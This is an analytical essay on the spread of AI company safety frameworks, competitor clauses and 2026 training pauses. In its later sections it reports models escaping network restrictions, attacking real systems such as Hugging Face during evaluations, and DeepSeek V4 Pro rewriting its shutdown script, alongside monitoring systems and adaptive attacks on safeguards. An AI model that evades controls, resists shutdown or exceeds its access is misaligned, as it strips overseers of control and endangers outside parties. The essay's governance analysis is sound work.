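When OpenAI held back GPT-2 and Google held back LaMDA, neither company had published a rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. A safety framework is an attempt at such a rule. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by December 2025 eleven other companies had published theirs. They may have been copying Anthropic or keeping a promise to governments, and some of their frameworks may have changed little about how they work.

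### How the first framework worked

Each of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's policy had its own tests and safeguards. Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which might give some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't provide. A model reached Level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights much better against theft. It also promised not to release a Level 3 model if expert testers could still get seriously dangerous help from it.

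Anthropic promised to test its models each time the effective computing power used to train them rose fourfold, to avoid testing a model long after it had become dangerous. It also promised to test them every three months, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

The most demanding part of Anthropic's framework was a promise to pause training or hold back releases if it became able to build stronger models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to frameworks, reproduces the original text. If a model proved able to help a novice make a biological weapon before Anthropic had secured the model's weights, for example, the company would have to stop building stronger models until it had secured them. This gave Anthropic a commercial reason to finish the security work early.

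METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so later adopters were copying a document that kept changing. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before governments and companies met at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies pledged there to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Four more companies signed the pledge later, according to METR.

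Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, published their frameworks in 2024. Six more companies published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

| Company | First published | METR's common elements, out of 9 | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute's framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | 34% | B− |
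| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | 20% | C |
| Magic | 2024 | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 2024 | 5 | 10% | – |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | 21% | C− |
| G42 | February 2025 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 | 18% | – |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | 18% | – |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 | 8% | – |
| xAI | draft in February 2025, final version in August | 6 | 16% | D |
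| Nvidia | by March 2025 | 5 | 16% | – |

The third column counts how many of nine common elements METR found in each framework. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a plan to update the document. Only eight set conditions for stopping development, and seven promised to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. The first three adopters did both. Of the nine later adopters, five set conditions for stopping and four made the testing promise. This partly fits the prediction, drawn from Anderson and Tushman's research, that followers leave out the most demanding parts, but Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements.

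According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledges published a framework. Of the other eight, IBM summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing by December 2025: Mistral, Inflection AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute. DeepSeek, which never signed the pledges, published its release policy in December 2026, bringing the number of companies with a framework to at least thirteen.

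### A slow race to the top

Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on a leading company showing that it can be cautious and still succeed. Once one company makes a public commitment, its rivals find it harder to argue that the commitment is impractical. Employees, customers and officials can then ask the rivals why they haven't made it too.

Critics reply that the frameworks spread slowly. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, and xAI finished its own 23 months after Anthropic. Before it had a framework, Meta released the weights of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which it can't take back. The chemical industry was slower, with the US trade association adopting Responsible Care four years after Canadian producers started it, but chemical plants also change more slowly than AI models. In 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind the best American ones, so a safety practice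 that takes 17 months to spread can arrive long after the ability it was meant to control.

Competition also works better on some safety problems than on others. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or deletes their files, so its maker has to fix the problem or lose them. They would hardly notice if the company had never tested whether the chatbot could help someone make a weapon, and most of the weapon's victims would not be the company's customers.

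Even if competition made most developers more careful, Mistral and the other companies without a framework could still release a dangerous model. The race to the top therefore needs something besides competition to bring in companies that don't want to take part, and Anthropic has not claimed otherwise.

### What the twelve companies promised

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company finds risks, how it decides what risk is acceptable, how it reduces risk, and who is in charge. Firmer commitments earned higher scores, so a company that said it "will" pause under stated conditions scored higher than one that said it "may consider" pausing.

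The median score was 18 percent. If one company adopted the best version of every practice that any of the twelve had described, it would score 54 percent. The median company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything. The difference was largest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best combination would score 75. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could borrow these practices. Setting an acceptable level of risk is harder, and the best combination would score only 39 percent on it.

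Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because their models were the most capable at the time. These five scored 24.8 percent on average, and the other seven companies scored 15.0 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than half of that gap. The other three frontier companies averaged 19.0 percent, and xAI scored no higher than Nvidia.

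The early adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, score 29.0 percent on average, compared with 15.8 percent for the nine companies that followed. However, the scores are for the versions in force in 2025, after the early adopters had had time to revise their frameworks. Not all of Google's revisions made its framework stronger. One of its danger thresholds had been AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, Google removed the number and referred only to a substantial acceleration.

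Companies outside the frontier five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, which has long run a large cloud business, wrote nearly three pages on how it protects its systems and named the encryption standards it uses. Nvidia promised regular safety drills. The leading developers had not adopted most of these ideas, so good practice has not spread easily from other companies to the leaders, whereas in radio it did.

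G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24 percent, ahead of Google DeepMind's 20 percent. It promised an outside audit every year and described a board of senior managers responsible for the risks of its most advanced models. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so the framework unsurprisingly suited SaferAI's criteria. G42 may also have found such promises easy to make, because a company whose models are far from the danger thresholds is unlikely to have to act on them soon.

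### Meta and xAI

Meta signed the Seoul pledges and published a substantive framework just before the Paris deadline. It listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and described the abilities a model would need to cause each one. Meta had the highest score for this kind of risk modeling, 41 percent. The framework was weaker on safeguards. Meta promised to reduce risks to "moderate levels" but did not define "moderate."

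Google DeepMind scored one percentage point less than Meta because Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts research and other safety work, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Either company could therefore appear more careful, depending on what the scorer counts.

xAI published the most detailed risk scenario of any company. It divided the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps, so that it could look for the points where safeguards would stop an attacker. Yet it had the lowest score for reducing risk, 5 percent. On the security of its model weights, for example, it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

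xAI also fell short of its own framework when it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the promised report on test results. Grok 4 scored above the limits that xAI's February draft had set for tests of hacking ability, and in August, a month after the release, the company published a final version without those limits. The final version also replaced a promise that outsiders would test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give them access to certain documents. Stelling and colleagues do not show why xAI made these changes, but the limits on hacking ability did not restrain the company.

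### Promises to the White House

Some of these companies had already made a broader set of promises to the US government in 2023. The eight promises included testing models before release, protecting their weights, marking AI-generated images and paying outsiders who find flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept them. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024.

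The companies met 53.3 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3 percent.

| Group | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other companies | 10 | 40.7% |

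The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign the White House promises, so the two comparisons in the table measure nearly the same thing. The seventh early signer, Inflection AI, was not a member and scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the companies that signed in September. Early signing didn't guarantee a good score, although Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

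The scoring favored some companies. Wang and colleagues gave a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and mostly awarded it for membership in the Frontier Model Forum. That point explains about three of the 34 percentage points separating members' scores from those of other companies. They also gave eight companies full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, although those companies made no models that generate either. Full credit was four points, or 13.3 percentage points, as much as Apple's whole score.

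Apple had less time than the others because it signed only five months before evidence collection ended. But it scored zero on marking the output of its image and sound models, and it was the only company that did not publish which uses of its models were inappropriate. Apple never signed the Seoul pledges. Its models are less capable than the leaders', so it has less reason to test them for weapons risks, but that doesn't explain why it failed to mark its images.

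Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure is probably right. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. If Google and Amazon, the only others with any points, met one each, the average is 16.7 percent.

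A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but keep its defenses secret so that thieves can't read about them. The study also has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether the promises changed their behavior. The early signers may have scored well because the White House first approached companies that already did much of what it wanted.

### The July 2026 safety index

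The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index uses broader evidence, including test results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and chose the experts itself, but the top three companies were also the first three to publish frameworks.

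Five of the nine companies had published frameworks by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The experts gave xAI a D for its framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework but received only a slightly lower grade, a D−, in the same category, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

Meta and xAI have moved in opposite directions. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that both had earned some of the worst grades possible. By July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited it with analysing in more detail how its models might cause harm. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the questionnaire. The experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A late start therefore doesn't determine how seriously a company takes the practice afterwards.

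The index also found gaps at the companies with the best documents. None of the nine had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The experts had to rely on what the companies disclosed and could not check whether official reports were true.

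The index also recorded the weakened promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

### What made the frameworks spread

The companies' texts show some signs of imitation. Anthropic's weapons threshold covers help to people with "basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's covers help to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's mentions people with a scientific or technical education. Google DeepMind introduced "Critical Capability Levels" in 2024, and Amazon published "Critical Capability Thresholds" the next year. Anthropic and G42 both promised to consult outside experts on "capability and safeguards assessments".

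Similar wording can also come from shared advisers. METR, which helped develop the idea for Anthropic, publishes sample frameworks and offers to help companies write their own, and SaferAI worked with G42. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's professional route, in which the same experts bring the same ideas to one organization after another. The Frontier Model Forum may have had a similar effect on its members by publishing reports on how to write and apply frameworks.

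Companies agreed on the form of the rules much more than on their content. Most used thresholds but set them at very different levels. xAI was concerned with attacks that would kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. The numbers would probably be closer if the companies had simply copied Anthropic or one another.

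Company size explains little of the difference in scores. The five technology giants on the list (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia) average 18.6 percent in Stelling and colleagues' study, and the other seven companies average 19.4. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last in the White House study, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much younger and smaller, came first and second. A large company can more easily afford safety staff, but it doesn't necessarily hire them or publish what they do.

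The timing points to outside pressure. Six companies with very different businesses published frameworks in the month of the Paris summit, and their customers are unlikely to have all begun asking for one at the same time. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul pledges. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, and neither had a framework by mid-2026. Companies that already planned to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, so the pledges can't be given full credit, but they probably explain why so many companies published when they did.

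The first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, came out before the Seoul summit, so pressure from the pledges made there can't explain them. OpenAI is the most likely to have imitated Anthropic directly. It announced a team to work on severe risks five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, and it had a framework two months later. But that speed also suggests that OpenAI had begun the work before it saw Anthropic's text. Google DeepMind published so close to the summit that it may already have known what governments would ask for.

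The most likely history combines these explanations. Anthropic and METR produced a workable design, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own versions, and governments then persuaded more companies to adopt the same kind of document. The Seoul pledges asked companies to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, which is close to Anthropic's if-then approach. The leading developers shaped the content of the frameworks, but a government deadline did more than their example to get the later companies to write one.

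Some companies have acted on their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its framework's threshold for weapons-related capabilities. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and added safeguards. The frameworks changed what both companies did, but neither gave up a release. xAI's handling of Grok 4 is the clearest case of a framework that did not change a company's practice.

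Most of the other companies have not yet faced such a test. Magic, Naver and Cohere have probably never had a model dangerous enough to trigger an expensive safeguard, so nobody knows whether they would pay for one. The Seoul pledges carried no penalty, and six of the companies that signed them missed the deadline and lost only some goodwill. California and the European Union have since written frameworks into law, which gives the largest developers a stronger reason to keep publishing them.

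## 2025 to 2026: leading developers tie their safeguards to their rivals'

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote one while still promising strict safeguards, and both treated careless rivals as an exceptional case. In February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its whole policy around that case. But later that year both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

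### The first clauses

Anthropic's clause came first, in the October 2024 version of its policy. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another company reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that lowering them would then add little to the existing risk. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

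In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it might adjust its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, a minimum Anthropic had not set for itself.

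A clause like this is reasonable for a single company, since criminals can use the rival's model instead. It becomes a problem when several companies tie their safeguards to one another's.

Suppose two companies each block 90 percent of dangerous requests, but each sees only part of the other's work and underestimates its rate by five percentage points. Under a rule that lets a company drop to one point above its rival, the first company believes the second blocks 85 percent and lowers its own rate to 86. The second then believes the first blocks 81 percent and drops to 82. After five such moves, one company blocks 70 percent and the other 74, although each always meant to be the more careful one. If both had judged correctly, neither could have loosened its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first guards against this mistake, but the facts may be hard to confirm because AI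 companies keep much of their safety work secret.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its rivals do and, separately, stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

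Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists both the safeguards the company plans for itself and those it recommends for the industry, and the two can differ widely. One threshold concerns AI that could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons. Anthropic plans to protect such a model at least as well as its current models, which have Level 3 safeguards. For the industry, it recommends protection that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to defeat, including much stronger security against the theft of model weights.

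Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the difficulty of testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took longer, and stronger models were available before the studies finished. These ambiguous results made it hard for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also thought the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organization RAND had described its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

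Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining easy requirements for future models, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

These difficulties explain why Anthropic wouldn't promise the strictest safeguards, but not why it stopped promising to wait until it had them, since a company can always decline to train a model. Anthropic justifies that change by arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would "set the pace". The argument is strongest when careless rivals are close behind, and much weaker when they are far behind or when the other leaders would pause too. Anthropic therefore kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its rivals.

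### When Anthropic still promises to wait

The promises are in Appendix A of the policy, and the ones that involve a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research, that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

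Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally achieved a ninefold increase each year in effective computing power, which counts both added computing and better methods, doubled progress would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count AI help that only offset a slowdown from other causes.

The table sets out what Anthropic promises in four situations. The appendix names three of them and leaves out the one in which a close rival has weak safety.

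| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
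| At least one such competitor has weak safety | Nothing specific to this situation | No |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models. Anthropic has promised that if both rivals can show they have contained the risk, it will hold its model back until Anthropic is at least as careful as they are. The promise doesn't apply if either rival has weak safeguards. It also doesn't apply if either is careful but too secretive to prove it, because Anthropic then lacks strong evidence about all of its competitors.

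A careless follower can also end a delay that has already begun. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leading team likewise takes less care as the second team closes the gap. However, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against weapons misuse whatever its rivals do.

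The appendix also leaves Anthropic free to do more than it promises there. In April 2026, the company added a passage about cases the appendix doesn't cover. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that in such cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic called the April change a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to little on the basis of this assurance, because the company could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word.

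### The argument over the broken promise

An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), and expected it to upset people who had thought the company was binding itself in advance. They had grounds for complaint, because Anthropic withdrew its September 2023 promise after 29 months, before reaching the capability levels at which keeping it would have become very expensive. By its own account, the company had managed the Level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Critics can conclude that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes burdensome. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which supports that conclusion.

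The employee replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, also argued that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not follow in practice.

Under a clause in its 2024 policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another company was dangerously careless at a danger threshold. This early warning makes the charge that Anthropic broke a promise less serious but doesn't fully answer it. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it admitted that careless rivals were not yet setting the pace of development, so it was changing its general rule because it expected to need the exception later.

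GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It hoped they would instead copy two new requirements: a published list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors'. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve that report. These rules make it harder to quietly use rivals as an excuse, although GovAI noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

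### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In the fall of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

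Anthropic's definition covers progress that it observes or expects, so an expectation is enough to meet the threshold. It is less clear whether an expectation also triggers the promises in Appendix A, which concern a highly capable model that exists or is imminent. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 is not such a model. If a future model that Anthropic expects to be highly capable counts as imminent, one of the promises applies, and which one depends on Anthropic's competitors.

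"Clear evidence" that Anthropic has a safe lead would be hard to find, because Google's best model tied Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in October, although that index doesn't measure automated research. Strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk would be just as hard to find. An OpenAI model got around its network restrictions in September, and the experts on the July safety index gave xAI's framework a D. Anthropic's position therefore best fits the situation for which it promises no delay.

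Anthropic did not rewrite the clause after reaching the threshold. Version 3.4, from July, was still the newest when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2. It also requires an outside review whenever a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public copy leaves out so much that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. This requirement applies regardless of what competitors do.

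### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down first. During a safety evaluation in July 2026, its models carried out a real cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release. It cited the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold afterwards.

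OpenAI also supervised its models more closely, using a new monitoring system that was supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the system used about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitored.

On September 20 an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI decided not to restart that training run. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed this work on October 1, eleven days after the escape, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause"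 again as new problems emerged.

OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI delayed it because it still had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

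Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company paused for safety or for another reason. 刘 quotes online commenters who suspected marketing, or a way to explain a disappointing training run. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. But investors were already unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, so a delay was commercially awkward. A company also has its own reasons to stop a model that attacks other firms' computers, so these pauses are weak evidence of how it would treat a danger that fell only on outsiders.

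### Anthropic's delay and whether rivals followed

Anthropic also had accidents that summer, when its models attacked real systems during outside tests. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended nonessential training. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

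An industry-wide slowdown could protect a leader's position, but slowing down alone puts it at risk. In October the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-sale documents that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic later did so to a limited extent. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

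Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company would use the time to better secure its model weights and improve its models' alignment, or how well their behavior matches human intentions. It was moving more than 100 technical employees toward such work (Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei did not rule out a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

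Appendix A probably didn't require Anthropic to delay its model, so the company did more than it had promised while close rivals kept developing theirs. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of its February rewrite. But Chinese open-weight models trailed the best American ones by four months, so Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing its lead over them. It took a larger risk with Google and OpenAI, whose best models were closer to its own. The delay didn't affect models already on sale, so it cost Anthropic little revenue at first.

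The next day, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. There was no sign of a matching delay in the first few days of December, but that is too soon to judge. OpenAI had paused earlier, after its own accidents, so its pauses were not a response to Anthropic's delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how he thinks such examples spread. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, but he gave no figures. Recruiting may work well for practices that researchers value and that place little burden on a company, but a six-week delay burdens a rival far more than most such practices do. He also rejected a general pause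 and outlined legislation that would slow the leading developers together.

By December 1, OpenAI had also proposed common rules requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before going beyond a series of agreed limits on AI's abilities, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued, much as Anthropic had in February, that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but had not decided where to set the first limit or how a company would pass the check.

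## 2025 to 2026: Chinese fast followers begin to publish safety rules

Anthropic and OpenAI made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do, so the companies just behind them now have more influence over how careful the leaders are. Many of those followers are Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, and for years they disclosed very little about safety. In the first week of December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its weights, and the start-up MiniMax launched a model but withheld some of its abilities from the public.

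### What Chinese developers had disclosed

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by the day of launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that the firm could match to a particular model.

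Test results for 22 models appeared after launch. They may still have helped users, but they came too late to help outsiders question the decision to release the models.

The count covers only what companies published, and they may have tested many more models in private. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek, in July 2025. CAICT's tests have identified high risks, but it has kept most results anonymous. Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal about these models that customers don't.

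The 857 models average about 95 per company, so they must include many small or specialized versions that nobody would expect to help build a weapon. American companies release such models too, and without the same count for them, readers can't tell how unusual the Chinese figure is.

Of the nine companies, four (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) are established technology firms and five (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) are start-ups. The totals combine the two groups, so they don't show whether the start-ups disclosed more. Other evidence suggests that some start-ups moved first. In August, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited Z.ai with two of the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer, within little more than a month. Z.ai then helped write the open-weight framework of November 2026, while Alibaba had not published a framework by June. But government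 testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the start-up Moonshot, did not block attempts to exploit software flaws.

Criticism of this silence had grown by the end of 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model without making clear whether it had tested the model for safety. It said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers must find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found a substantial gap in safety between the three best companies and a group that included Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The lower group also included the American companies Meta and xAI, so nationality did not fully explain the gap.

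### An outside evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek later paid an outside organization, Concordia AI, to test one of its models and let Concordia AI publish the results. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on November 26. Concordia AI chose and ran the tests itself, and DeepSeek had no say in the findings. They agreed on the fee beforehand, so it did not depend on the results.

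These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report. Concordia AI may still hope for more work from DeepSeek and other developers. It also helped write a framework that DeepSeek has since used, so it is partly an adviser as well as an examiner. However, it did publish some results that were awkward for its client.

The evaluation covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can put around a model on its own servers. It compared the results with those of DeepSeek's April version and of models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

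In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models. Concordia AI was most concerned about hacking and biology. The model could help a person find and exploit software flaws, for example, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was substantially safer than the April version.

Much of the protection came from the guardrails. In tests of whether the model would accept being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their attacks to get around its safeguards. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's guardrails.

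The same problem affects other open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI also noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those work on Z.ai's servers.

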